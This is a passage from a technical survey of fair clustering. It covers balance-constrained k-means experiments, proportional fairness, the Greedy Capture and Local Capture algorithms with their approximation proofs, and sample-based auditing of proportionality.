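| Census 1994 | 32,561 | age, education, survey weight, capital gain, weekly hours | sex, race | up to 15% |
| Credit card | 30,000 | age, credit limit, six bills, six payments | marital status, education | up to 6% |

Because their k-means objective is the square root of the sum of squares, an increase of 15% corresponds to 32% in the sum itself.

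Colorblind clustering of the credit card data missed the bounds by up to 192 people, so the result there is not due to clusters that were already balanced. Reassigning people among the same centers fixed the imbalance with little loss of clustering quality. Balancing two attributes often lost only slightly more quality than balancing one. When Bera and colleagues loosened the bounds, the loss shrank toward zero.

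They also checked how much of the clustering cost was due to their algorithm. On samples of 600 or 1,000 records with one protected attribute, they computed a lower bound on the cost of any clustering with the same fairness violations. Their algorithm's cost was at most 15% above this bound, far better than the factor of ρ + 2 they had proved.

### Setting the balance directly

In *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026) let the analyst choose a tolerance between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 10% means that every cluster must reach 90% of the whole dataset's balance. When there are more than two groups, they define balance as the smallest ratio between any two groups.

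Their three heuristics extend Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means. It alternates between assigning points to the nearest center and moving each center to the mean of its points. The heuristics add the required balance as a constraint on the assignment:

- The first solves an integer program, which assigns whole people and can handle several protected attributes.
- The second assigns one group at a time with a minimum-cost flow. If the required balance is 0.42 and a center has received 1,000 married clients, it must get between 420 and 2,380 single ones. This works for one protected attribute only, and rounding may cause tiny violations.
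- The third combines nearby people into batches, 100 in the largest test, and assigns whole batches. It counts each batch's members by group, so the final clusters still meet the requirement.

None of the three has a proved approximation factor. The table shows how much higher the sum of squares is for their best clusterings than for the best result of Lloyd's algorithm. The bank figures come from the integer program and the census figures from the flow method.

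| Dataset | Required balance | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 40,004 records, married or single | 0.47 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| | 0.42 | 0% | 4% | 13% | 16% |
| | 0.33 | 0% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Census 1990, 2,458,285 records, by sex | 0.90 | 0% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| | 0.75 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

The choice of algorithm strongly affects these numbers, as it did in the 2017 experiments. The next table compares the heuristics with the tree-based fairlet method of Backurs and colleagues. Times are averages per run, with ranges covering different values of k and the required balance. The last column is for k = 15 and a balance of 0.90.

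| Method | Time, bank | Time, census | Extra cost, census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 20–452 s | – | – |
| Flow | 2–6 s | 84–739 s | 16% |
| Batches | – | 2–3 s | 36% |
| Tree-based fairlets | 37–201 s | 719–857 s | 45% |

On the bank data with k = 15 and the strictest requirement, the objective value was more than twice that of the colorblind clustering for the best fairlet clustering, and 19% above it for the integer program.

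A constraint also gives better control than a weight on fairness in the objective. Mantuano and colleagues tested a 2024 method by Li and colleagues that uses such a weight on 5,000 bank records. With ten clusters, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered the balance from 0.161 to 0.118. With the integer program, balance fell roughly in proportion to the increase in tolerance, until it reached the colorblind level at a tolerance of about 60%.

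### How far a measured price carries over

A small measured loss in quality is more informative than a large one. If an algorithm finds a balanced clustering whose objective value is 5% worse than the colorblind result's, the best balanced clustering is at most 5% worse than that result. A measured loss of 45% may only mean that the algorithm missed much better balanced clusterings.

But a small loss in quality on one dataset does not mean the loss will be small on another. Mantuano and colleagues generated two sets of 21 points, each with three equally large groups. In one set, all points came from the same bell-shaped distribution, and in the other, each group had its own. The table gives the objective value (lower is better) of the best perfectly balanced clustering found, divided by the best colorblind value.

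| k | Same distribution | Separate distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 5.82 |

Exact solvers proved the balanced clustering optimal in all cases except k = 4 and k = 5 with separate distributions. In the right-hand column, going from two to five clusters cut the colorblind cost by three-quarters, because more centers could serve each group separately, but the balanced cost fell by only a tenth.

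An analyst can therefore make balance seem to reduce clustering quality only slightly by choosing a small k. Dickerson and colleagues criticize researchers in the field for testing a range of values of k without asking how many clusters the data contain, and for rarely justifying their choice of the attributes that determine the distances.

The attributes matter because balance greatly reduces clustering quality only when the groups are far apart on the attributes used to measure distance. In Bera and colleagues' k-median test on 600 census records, survey weight and capital gains must account for nearly all of the distance, as in the 2017 experiment. A small loss of quality in such a test is poor evidence of how much would be lost by balancing clusters based on age and education.

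The strictest balance requirement can also differ between datasets. In the sample of 5,000 bank clients, there are 47 single and 19 divorced clients for every 100 married ones, so the balance of the whole dataset is 0.19. Even at zero tolerance, a cluster needs only about 19 single clients per 100 married ones. With ten clusters, a balance of 0.161 raised the clustering cost by 0.6%. In the larger bank dataset, which leaves out divorced clients, the strictest requirement is about 47 single clients per 100 married ones, and it raised the clustering cost by 15%.

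## Proportionally fair clustering and the Greedy Capture algorithm

Balance can force people into clusters whose centers represent them badly. Chen and colleagues treat bad representation itself as unfair. They assume that each person wants a nearby center and does not care who else is in the cluster. Any group of at least n/k of the n people is entitled to one of the k centers, whatever its members have in common. When the bank divides 100,000 applicants into ten segments, for example, any 10,000 of them are entitled to a new center if each of them would be closer to it than to their current one.

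The threshold of n/k comes from dividing the n people evenly among the k centers. Kellerhals and Peters (2025) note in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* that it is known as the Hare quota in the study of elections. A population of n contains at most k separate groups of n/k people, so there are enough centers to give each group one. But groups can overlap, and it can then be impossible to satisfy all their claims.

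### Blocking coalitions

Let X be the set of chosen centers and D(i) the distance from person i to the nearest one. A blocking coalition is a set of at least n/k people for whom some possible center y satisfies

d(i, y) < D(i) for every member i.

The clustering is proportional if it has no blocking coalition. Since this is not always achievable, Chen and colleagues also define an approximate version. A clustering is ρ-proportional if no set of at least n/k people has a possible center y with

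ρ · d(i, y) < D(i) for every member i.

Here ρ limits how much a large group could gain by switching. In the earlier sections, ρ was the approximation factor of a colorblind algorithm.

The definition covers a huge number of groups, but checking it is easy. It is enough to count, for each possible center, the people who are more than ρ times closer to it than to their nearest chosen center. The clustering is ρ-proportional if every count is below n/k. Smaller groups have no claim, so 9,999 of the bank's applicants could all be much closer to some other center without violating the guarantee.

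Chen and colleagues start from a broader principle, under which a group of at least rn/k people may claim r centers. This is no stricter than the one-center version, because people care only about their nearest center. Suppose r new centers would bring everyone in such a group closer. If each member picks the nearest of the r, at least n/k of them pick the same center, and those people already form a blocking coalition.

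### Eleven parks for a city and ten villages

Micha and Shah (2020), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, illustrate the idea with a dense city of 10,000 people and, far away from it, ten villages of 100 people each. The villages are closer to one another than to the city, but clearly separate. Given eleven parks to place, k-means puts one in the city and one in each village. A proportional allocation would provide one park per 1,000 people, so the city would get ten and the villages would share one.

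Suppose the city consists of ten compact neighborhoods of 1,000 people, 250 meters apart along a road, and the villages are 10 kilometers apart along another road. Moving a park from the villages to the city would leave two villages sharing a park 5 kilometers from each, which would add 200 · 5² = 5,000 to the sum of squares. A second park in the city would reduce the sum by only about 3,900, so k-means places just one there.

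Proportionality rules this out. Each neighborhood has 1,000 people, just enough to claim a park, and if it had none, all its residents would be closer to a new one there. So all ten neighborhoods must get a park. There are also 1,000 villagers in total, so they can claim the eleventh.

This plan isn't obviously better. Even if the villages' park is in the middle of the row, people in the outermost villages live 45 kilometers from it. Under the k-means plan, every village has its own park and nobody in the city lives much more than a kilometer from one. Proportionality depends on how many people would gain from a new center, not on how much they would gain, as long as each person's gain exceeds the factor ρ.

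The definition also does not guarantee the city ten parks. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, consider the extreme case of 10,000 people at one point and 1,000 at another. Placing one center at the first point and ten at the second is then proportional, because everyone is at distance zero from a center and nobody could be closer to one.

### How proportionality differs from balance

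Unlike balance, which limits who may share a cluster, proportionality restricts only the choice of centers, and everyone is then assigned to the nearest one. It also needs no information about protected groups.

In the earlier example, two women are at 0 and 1, two men are at 10 and 11, and k = 2, so any two people can claim a center. Centers at 0 and 10 are proportional, because only the woman at 1 and the man at 11 could be closer to another center, and no single center would be closer to both. But each cluster contains only one sex, so the balance is 0.

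The balanced clustering, with centers at 0 and 11, assigns the woman at 1 and the man at 10 each to a center ten units away. Both would be closer to a center at 1, so they would form a blocking coalition if one measured distance to assigned centers.

The definition names no groups, so it covers women, or any other protected group, only when at least n/k people would all be closer to the same new center. This threshold also limits the influence of outliers. A single remote person can determine the best k-center solution but cannot claim a center under proportional fairness unless n/k is 1 or less.

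### The core in economics

Chen and colleagues derive proportionality from the core, a concept from economics. In a market, an allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves.

Centers are more like public goods, since many people can use the same one. For public goods, a group's own resources are its share of the common budget. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) applies this idea to cities that let residents vote on public spending. A spending plan is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of the budget to fund a plan that all its members prefer.

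Suppose 51 of 100 residents want only a library and the other 49 want only a gym. A majority vote could give the library the entire budget. A core allocation gives the library 51% and the gym 49%, because each group could fund that much with its own share.

Fain and Munagala also co-wrote the 2019 clustering paper, in which the budget is k centers. A group of n/k people has a 1/k share of the budget, or exactly one center. People in this model care only about their nearest center, whereas residents can benefit from several projects at once.

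Another difference is that a city can split its money between projects in any proportion, but it can't open half a center. Fain and colleagues recount Foley's 1970 proof that, under mild conditions, the core always contains at least one plan when spending is divisible. No comparable guarantee holds for whole centers. Recent papers still use the word "core" and say that a ρ-proportional clustering is in the ρ-core. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026), Cookson, Deltl and Oh trace this usage to a 2025 paper by Ebadian and Micha.

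### Six people and three centers

Chen and colleagues show that exact proportionality can be impossible with only six people and k = 3, where any two people can claim a center. Three people live in one town, which has three possible centers, and the other three live in an identical town very far away. The table gives the distances within a town.

| | Center x₁ | Center x₂ | Center x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
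| **Person a₁** | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Person a₂** | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Person a₃** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With three centers for two towns, one town gets at most one. If it gets none, all its residents can gain enormously from a new center. If it gets one, two of the three residents always prefer another:

| The town's only center | Who prefers another | Their distances now | Their distances after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
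| x₁ | a₁ and a₂ prefer x₃ | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| x₂ | a₂ and a₃ prefer x₁ | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| x₃ | a₃ and a₁ prefer x₂ | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |

Both members of the coalition halve their distance in every case, so no clustering is ρ-proportional for any ρ below 2. Placing one center in one town and two in the other achieves a factor of exactly 2. The preferences form the same kind of cycle as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

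In this example, nobody's own location can be a center, but Chen and colleagues also give one in which the centers must be chosen from the people. Three towns, far from each other, have 303 people each, with 100 at each of the points a₁, a₂ and a₃ and one at each of x₁, x₂ and x₃. With k = 5, a group needs 182 people to claim a center, and at least one town gets no more than one center. If that center is x₁, x₂ or x₃, 200 people can halve their distance as before. If it is a₁, the 200 people at a₂ and a₃ are 3 units away from it but only 2 and 1 from x₁, so they all improve by a factor of at least 1.5. The cases of a₂ and a₃ are symmetric, so the example rules out any ρ below 1.5.

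On a line, an exactly proportional clustering always exists if every person's location can be a center. Micha and Shah note that placing a center at every n/k-th person from left to right is enough. People who prefer a new center must live strictly between the two chosen centers on either side of it, or beyond the first or last one. Fewer than n/k people live in any such stretch.

### Greedy Capture

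For general metrics, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy Capture. It grows a ball around every possible center, all at the same speed, and opens a center as soon as its ball contains enough people:

1. Start with radius 0 and no open centers, and increase the radius of all the balls together.
2. When the ball around an unopened center contains at least n/k uncaptured people, open that center. It captures them.
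3. When the ball around an open center reaches another uncaptured person, the center captures that person too.
4. Stop when no uncaptured people remain, and assign everyone to the nearest open center.

Each new center takes at least n/k of the remaining people, so the algorithm opens at most k centers. Instead of growing the balls continuously, a program can sort the distances between the n people and the m possible centers and process them in order, which takes time roughly proportional to mn. Greedy Capture starts where people live closest together, whereas Gonzalez's rule picks the most remote person at every step.

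Suppose six homes are at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 14 on a line, and a town can build two parks. The possible sites are A at 2, B at 5 and C at 12. Any three homes can claim a park.

| Radius | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | B's ball contains homes 4 and 6, one too few |
| 2 | A's ball contains homes 0, 2 and 4, so A opens |
| 3 | B's ball reaches home 8, but only 6 and 8 are still uncaptured |
| 4 | A captures home 6, and C's ball contains only homes 8 and 14 |
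| 6 | A captures home 8 |
| 12 | A captures home 14 |

Greedy Capture opens only site A. Homes 4, 6 and 8 are 2, 4 and 6 units from A, respectively, but only 1, 1 and 3 units from B. They form a blocking coalition because all three would be closer to B. Each would be at least twice as close, so the result is 2-proportional but not proportional for any smaller factor. B never opened because A had already captured home 4.

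The town still has to place its second park. Adding a park cannot increase any home's distance to its nearest park, so it cannot make the result less proportional. Placing it at site B would make the result exactly proportional. If it went at C, homes 4, 6 and 8 would still prefer B, but home 8's distance to its nearest park would be only 4/3 of its distance to B, so the result would be 4/3-proportional.

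### Why the bound is 1 + √2

Chen and colleagues prove that Greedy Capture always produces a (1 + √2)-proportional clustering, which means that no group of n/k people can all become more than about 2.414 times closer to their center by switching to the same new center.

To prove it, take any set of at least n/k people and any possible center y. Let f be the member of the set farthest from y, and let r be the distance from f to y. The ball of radius r around y therefore contains the whole set. There are two cases.

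**If no member is within r of an open center**, then no center could have captured any of the members by the time the balls reached radius r. The ball around y then contained at least n/k uncaptured people, so the algorithm would have opened y. But then every member would be within r of an open center, so this case cannot occur.

**Some member i is within r of an open center x.** Switching to y makes i closer by a factor of at most

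d(i, x) / d(i, y) ≤ r / d(i, y).

For f, the triangle inequality bounds the distance to x by going through y and i:

d(f, x) ≤ d(f, y) + d(y, i) + d(i, x) ≤ r + d(i, y) + r.

Since f is at distance r from y, switching makes f closer by a factor of at most 2 + d(i, y)/r.

Now let z = r/d(i, y). The factor for i is at most z, and the factor for f is at most 2 + 1/z. The smaller of the two is therefore at most

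min(z, 2 + 1/z).

As z grows, the first term rises and the second falls, so the minimum is largest where they are equal. They are equal when z² − 2z − 1 = 0, which has the positive solution z = 1 + √2. At least one of the two people therefore gains by no more than this factor, so the set cannot block. If i lives exactly at y, z is infinite, but f then gains by a factor of at most 2.

The two people limit each other's gains. For i to gain a lot, i must be very close to y. But i is also within r of x, so x cannot be far from y, which leaves f less to gain from the switch. In the park example, i is home 4 and f is home 8, so r = 3 and z = 3. The bound for this coalition is min(3, 2⅓) = 2⅓, and the actual factor is 2.

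### An instance that reaches the bound

Greedy Capture's approximation factor can come arbitrarily close to 1 + √2. Two distances in Chen and colleagues' example slightly violate the triangle inequality, but once they are corrected, each half of the example fits on a line. One half has three people at 0, 1.414 and 3.394, with possible centers y at 1 and x at 2.404. The other half is an identical copy very far away. With k = 3, two of the six people are enough to claim a center.

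The ball around x contains the two people on the right at radius 0.99. The ball around y would contain the two on the left at radius 1, just too late. Once x has opened, the person at 0 is the only one left for y, so y never opens. The two people on the left would both be much closer to it:

| Person at | Distance to x | Distance to y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.404 | 1 | 2.404 |
| 1.414 | 0.990 | 0.414 | 2.390 |

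As the gap between the two radii shrinks from 0.01 toward zero, both ratios approach 1 + √2, and the same happens in the copy. The algorithm opens only two of the three centers, but opening the third would fix only one of the copies.

Opening y in both copies would have been exactly proportional, so this example shows a limit of the algorithm, not of the problem. Until 2026, the best factor that is always achievable was known only to be between 2 and 2.414. That year, Cookson and colleagues raised the lower bound to 2.1508 for general metrics. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that a factor of 2 is always achievable if every person's location can be a center.

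### Local Capture

Greedy Capture can miss an exactly proportional clustering even when one exists, so Chen and colleagues also propose a search method called Local Capture. The analyst chooses a target ρ, and the method repairs violations one at a time:

1. Start with k random centers.
2. Go through the possible centers. For each one, count the people who are more than ρ times closer to it than to their nearest chosen center.
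3. If the count is at least n/k, add that center and remove the chosen center that currently serves the fewest people.
4. Stop after a full pass without any swaps.

In the park example, suppose the search starts with sites A and C and a target of ρ = 1. Homes 4, 6 and 8 are closer to B than to A or C, so the search adds B. It then removes C, which serves only two homes while A serves four. No three homes would now prefer the same other site, so the search stops at A and B, which is an exactly proportional choice.

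If Local Capture stops, its result is ρ-proportional, because the last pass found no blocking coalition. But it may never stop. In the six-person example, every choice of centers leaves a coalition of two people who can both halve their distance, so the search never ends for any ρ below 2. Suppose it starts with x₁ in the first town and two centers in the second. It adds x₃ for a₁ and a₂ and removes a center from the second town. Two people there now form a blocking coalition, and adding a center for them removes one from the first town, so the first town has one center and the second has two again.

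Chen and colleagues have no proof that the method will find a ρ-proportional clustering, even if one exists. Each swap satisfies one coalition without checking whether removing the other center creates a new blocking coalition. They therefore use binary search to find the lowest target ρ at which the method stops within a few passes. In their experiments, it consistently found nearly proportional clusterings.

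Each pass takes time roughly proportional to mn², compared with mn for a complete run of Greedy Capture. Both methods can run on a random sample of the people. Chen and colleagues prove that a sample of about k³/ε² people, times a logarithmic factor, is enough if a group must be larger by a factor of 1 + ε to make a claim. For the bank's ten segments and ε = 0.1, k³/ε² alone is 100,000, which equals the bank's total number of applicants, so this guarantee would help only with a much larger dataset, fewer segments or a larger ε.

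## What proportionality costs in k-median and k-means quality

Proportionality, like balance, can raise the cost of a clustering by any factor. Chen and colleagues show this with six people and k = 3, so any two people can claim a center. Two people are at a, two at b, one at c and one at d. Points a and b are one unit apart, and every other distance is a large number L.

If there is no center at a, the two people there are at least one unit from the nearest center, and a center at a would bring both to distance zero. The same goes for b, so every proportional clustering opens a and b. The third center can serve c or d but not both, which leaves one of the two people at c and d L units from the nearest center. The clustering with the lowest objective value opens c, d and only one of a and b.

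| Objective | Centers at a, b and c | Centers at a, c and d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | L | 1 | L |
| k-median | L | 2 | L/2 |
| k-means | L² | 2 | L²/2 |

All three ratios grow without limit as L grows. Relaxing the requirement to ρ-proportionality does not help, because the people at a would go from distance 1 to distance 0, an improvement by more than any finite factor. If L is large enough, any clustering whose cost is within a fixed factor of the optimum leaves a or b without a center, so it is not ρ-proportional for any ρ.

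The loss can also be small. In the earlier park example, the homes are at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 14, and the town can build on two of three sites: A at 2, B at 5 and C at 12.

| Sites | Sum of distances | Sum of squares | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 14 | 44 | 4/3 |
| B and C | 15 | 49 | 1 |
| A and B | 16 | 96 | 1 |

Choosing B and C gives exact proportionality and increases the total distance by 7% and the sum of squares by 11%. But Local Capture stopped at A and B, where the sum of squares is more than twice the minimum. Neither Local Capture nor Greedy Capture uses these totals to choose centers, so their results can overstate the increase that proportionality requires.

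### A linear program with proportionality as a constraint

Chen and colleagues therefore also look for a proportional clustering with a low k-median cost. A separate constraint for every possible coalition would be far too many, so they use one per possible center. For a possible center j, let R_j be the smallest radius at which a ball around j contains at least n/k people. The constraint requires some chosen center to lie within γR_j of j, for a fixed number γ. Their lemma links this to proportionality in both directions:

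- If every j has a chosen center within γR_j, the clustering is (1 + γ)-proportional.
- If a clustering is γ-proportional, every j has a chosen center within (1 + γ)R_j.

For the first statement, take any coalition of at least n/k people who want to switch to j. The member i farthest from j is at least R_j from j. By the triangle inequality, i is at most d(i, j) + γR_j from a chosen center, which is at most (1 + γ) · d(i, j). So switching to j reduces i's distance by a factor of at most 1 + γ.

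For the second, the n/k people nearest to j do not block, so at least one of them, i, has a chosen center within γ · d(i, j). That center is at most (1 + γ) · d(i, j) from j, and d(i, j) is at most R_j.

The linear program lets centers open partially. Let y_j be the open fraction of center j and z_ij the fraction of person i that goes to j. The program minimizes Σ d(i, j) · z_ij under these constraints:

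- Each person's fractions z_ij add up to 1.
- z_ij is at most y_j, so people can use a center only as far as it is open.
- The fractions y_j add up to at most k.
- For every possible center j, the open fractions within γR_j of j add up to at least 1.

Without the last constraint, this is the standard program for k-median. If γ = 1 + ρ, every ρ-proportional clustering satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is at most the k-median objective of the best such clustering.

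The program may also accept clusterings that are not ρ-proportional. In the park example, R_j is 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. With ρ = 1, the program requires a park within 4 units of A, 6 of B and 12 of C. Every pair of sites meets these conditions, including A and C.

### Rounding to whole centers

To turn the fractions into whole centers, Chen and colleagues adapt an existing rounding method for k-median, which requires that every person's location be a possible center:

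1. Merge people at nearby locations until the remaining locations are far apart. Nobody moves more than four times their average distance to a center in the fractional solution.
2. Move each partial center to the nearest remaining location, then adjust the amounts until every remaining location has either half a center or a whole one.
3. Open every whole center. For each half center, open either that one or the nearest other one.

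The final cost is at most 8 times the program's minimum, and therefore at most 8 times the cost of the best ρ-proportional clustering. The resulting clustering is (27(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportional. According to Chen and colleagues, the factor 27 falls to 13 if the possible centers are exactly the people's locations.

The factor of 27 comes from adding up the moves. Anyone within γR_j of j has enough open centers within 2γR_j, so step 1 moves them at most 8γR_j, to a location within 9γR_j of j. The proof uses the same limit for the partial centers in step 2. Two half centers within 9γR_j of j are at most 18γR_j apart, so step 3 opens a center within 27γR_j of j.

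The limit of 9γR_j holds for a partial center only if someone lives at its site. If the site is empty, the nearest remaining location can be 10γR_j from it, and thus 11γR_j from j. The same argument then gives 33 instead of 27, but the result is still proportional up to a constant multiple of ρ.

These constants make the guarantee weak. Even if an exactly proportional clustering exists, the stated bound is 55, or 27 if the possible centers are the people's locations. A large group could therefore be assigned a center 20 times as far away as the one it wants. The cost bound is also relative to the best proportional clustering, which in the six-person example has a much higher cost than the ordinary optimum. Chen and colleagues did not include the program in their experiments.

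### Better constants from individual fairness

Later research on individual fairness, a related notion, allows much better constants. Individual fairness requires everyone to have a center within β times the radius of the smallest ball around them that contains n/k people. If the possible centers are the people's locations, this is the program's proximity constraint with β in place of γ. Kellerhals and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, prove the same two-way link between individual fairness and proportionality and show that its factors are the best possible.

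An algorithm that minimizes cost under individual fairness can therefore replace the linear program. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) credits Vakilian and Yalçıner with a k-median algorithm that has a cost factor of 7.081 + ε and places a center within 3 times each person's permitted radius. If the permitted radii are 1 + ρ times the basic ones, the lemma implies that the result is (3(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportional. For ρ = 1, the proportionality factor is 7 instead of 27, and the cost factor is also slightly better.

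Chen and colleagues also wanted a method that avoids solving a linear program on the entire dataset. *A Subquadratic Time Approximation Algorithm for Individually Fair k-Center* (2024) cites such a method for both k-median and k-means, with running time proportional to nk². It approximates the cost within a constant factor and exceeds the radii by at most a factor of 6, which gives 13-proportionality for ρ = 1.

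### Experiments on flowers, patients and network traffic

Chen and colleagues compared their two capture algorithms with k-means++, which is Lloyd's algorithm with spread-out starting centers. Each dataset's own points served as the possible centers.

| Dataset | Proportionality | k-means objective |
|---|---|---|
| Iris: 150 flowers of three species | Local Capture and k-means++ always exactly proportional | similar |
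| Diabetes: 768 patients | Local Capture always below ρ = 1.01; k-means++ not always exactly proportional | different, but mostly of the same order of magnitude |
| KDD: 100,000 records of network traffic | ρ much lower for Local Capture, by three to four orders of magnitude | much lower for k-means++, by three to four orders of magnitude |

Despite its proportionality guarantee, Greedy Capture was less proportional than k-means++ on the Iris and Diabetes datasets, as Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024) note in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*.

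Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers explain the conflict on KDD. Three of its 23 traffic classes make up 98.3% of the data. With k = 10, a group needs 10,000 records to claim a center, so a few remote records are too few to claim one. Yet one record 1,000 units from its center adds as much to the sum of squares as a million records at one unit. An algorithm that minimizes this sum will place centers on the outliers and make large, dense groups share. If the records in a dense group are nearly identical, a center of their own would be at almost zero distance from them, which makes ρ very large. The outliers correspond to c and d in the six-person example.

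Some of the gap in the k-means objective between Local Capture and k-means++ may be avoidable, because Local Capture does not optimize that objective. On KDD, it also ran on a sample of 5,000 records with only 400 possible centers, while k-means++ used all 100,000 records.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues measured the conflict by how many extra centers were needed to resolve it. They started with the centers from both the Local Capture and k-means++ solutions, 2k in total, which keeps the proportionality of the first and the low objective of the second. They then removed centers one by one, as long as ρ stayed within 1.2 times Local Capture's value and the k-means objective within 1.5 times that of k-means++. The threshold for a claim remained n/k for the original k. On KDD, at most three extra centers were left for any k up to 10. Since the removal was greedy, fewer might have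 been enough. In the six-person example, one extra center reduces the objective to zero and satisfies everyone.

If a bank finds that proportionality and clustering quality conflict severely with ten segments, it might do better to add two or three segments than to choose between the two goals.

### Measurements since 2024

*Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) tested k-means++ and k-medoids, a version of k-median whose centers are data points, on Iris, Diabetes and a census dataset, using samples of 100 people from the last two. Each person's loss was a weighted average of the distance to their center and the distance to the farthest member of their cluster.

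On these data, k-means++ violated proportionality substantially, especially when k was large or most of the weight was on the distance to the center. K-medoids came close to exact proportionality as that weight approached 100%. Two algorithms designed for proportionality stayed close to exact proportionality throughout, and they did only slightly worse on the standard objectives when k was large or most of the weight was on the distance to the center.

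This suggests that much of the conflict comes from squaring the distances. An organization that wants a low objective value and rough proportionality could try k-medoids before any specialized algorithm. But the six-person example rules out a guarantee for k-median too. Samples of 100 people from these datasets are also weak evidence about data with outliers as extreme as those in KDD.

For clusters without centers, where people care only about who else is in their cluster, Caragiannis and colleagues found that a variant of Greedy Capture was much fairer than k-means++ and k-medoids. The variant's values on three standard objectives were always less than twice those of the other two algorithms.

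### Auditing a clustering with a random sample

Because the conflict varies widely between datasets, an organization may prefer to keep its usual algorithm and audit the result. For each possible center y, the audit divides each person's distance to their current center by their distance to y. The n/k-th largest ratio (rounding n/k up) is the largest factor by which every member of a large enough coalition could reduce their distance by switching to y. The maximum of this value over all possible centers, or 1 if that is greater, is the smallest ρ for which the clustering is ρ-proportional.

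With parks at A and C, the ratios for site B are 4 for the home at 6, 2 for the home at 4 and 4/3 for the home at 8. The other three homes have ratios below 1. A coalition needs three homes, so the relevant ratio is the third largest, which is again 4/3.

An exact audit takes time proportional to (k + m)n for m possible centers, which may be longer than the clustering took. Chen and colleagues shorten the audit by using the same random sample of roughly k³/ε² people that speeds up their capture algorithms. The sampled audit can miss only coalitions slightly above the threshold. With ten segments and ε = 0.1, it could miss a coalition of 10,500 of the bank's 100,000 applicants but would very likely detect one of 11,000.

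For one clustering and one possible center, the audit estimates the share of people who would be more than ρ times closer to that center. The threshold for this share is 1/k, so the error must be at most ε/k. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this takes a sample of about k²/ε² people. For the estimates to hold for every possible clustering at once, the proof must cover all choices of k centers out of m, which multiplies the sample size by about k · log m.

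An auditor who checks a single clustering, chosen without using the sample, doesn't need the extra factor of k. With ten clusters, 1,000 possible centers, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample of about 53,000 people for one clustering and about 320,000 for all possible clusterings. Neither number depends on population size.

Other notions of proportionality are harder to audit. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* by Aziz and colleagues defines one that entitles larger groups to several nearby centers. In *Check, Please*, He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) prove that verifying it is coNP-complete, so a fast exact check is unlikely. They propose a related condition that an auditor can check in time proportional to mn · log n + mnk, but have so far tested it only on synthetic data.

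## How close to exact proportionality a clustering can come

In 2019, Chen and colleagues showed that Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.414, while their six-person example ruled out only factors below 2. The first progress on closing this gap came in special cases that restrict either the distances or where centers can go.

### Euclidean distance and the balls of Apollonius

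Micha and Shah prove that Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 when a center can go anywhere in the space and distance is measured in a straight line.

Suppose every member of a coalition would be more than ρ times closer to a new center y than to a chosen center x. In Euclidean space, the points at least ρ times closer to y than to x form a ball, named after Apollonius of Perga, whose radius is ρ/(ρ² − 1) times the distance from x to y. This ball contains the whole coalition. On a line with x at 0, y at 1 and ρ = 2, it is the interval from 2/3 to 2, which has center 4/3 and radius 2/3. In a general metric, the triangle inequality shows only that the coalition lies in a ball around y whose radius is 1/(ρ − 1) times the distance from x to y, or 1 in this example.

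A smaller ball helps because Greedy Capture opens a center as soon as a ball contains enough people. Let A · d(x, y) be the radius of the ball that contains the coalition. Some center must capture a member by the time the balls reach this radius, or the algorithm would open a center for the coalition. Let i be the first member captured and x the center that captures i. Then d(i, x) is at most A · d(x, y), and d(i, y) is less than d(i, x)/ρ, so

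d(x, y) ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) < (1 + 1/ρ) · A · d(x, y).

The coalition can therefore exist only if (1 + 1/ρ) · A is greater than 1. In Euclidean space this product is 1/(ρ − 1), so ρ must be below 2. In a general metric, where the ball is larger, the same condition gives ρ < 1 + √2, which is the 2019 bound.

Straight-line distances alone do not guarantee this improvement. The earlier example in which Greedy Capture approaches 1 + √2 fits on a line, but it allows only a few centers, none of them at the middle of the Apollonius ball.

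Greedy Capture does no better than 1 + √2 (about 2.414) for two other common distances, even if centers can go anywhere. The L1 distance adds up the differences in each coordinate, and the L∞ distance takes only the largest difference. In the L1 example, four distant towns have seven homes each, at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1.414) and just beyond (1, 1.414) and (−1, 1.414). With 28 homes and k = 7, any four homes can claim a center. At radius 1, the algorithm opens a center at (0, 0) in every town, and the three remaining centers leave at least one town without a second center. In that town, the home at (0, 1) and the three homes in the top row would all be at least about 2.414 times closer to a center at (0, 1.414). With straight-line distances, the two outer homes would be only about 1.73 times closer.

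### What no algorithm can achieve in the plane

Micha and Shah also prove limits that apply to every algorithm. For Euclidean distance, take two distant groups of three people, with each group at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and let k = 3. One group gets at most one center. The distances from any point to the three corners add up to at least √3, so the two largest add up to at least 2/√3. The two people farthest from the center are 1 apart, so they can choose a point on the side between them that divides it in the ratio of their current distances. Both then get closer by a factor of at least 2/√3, or about 1.155.

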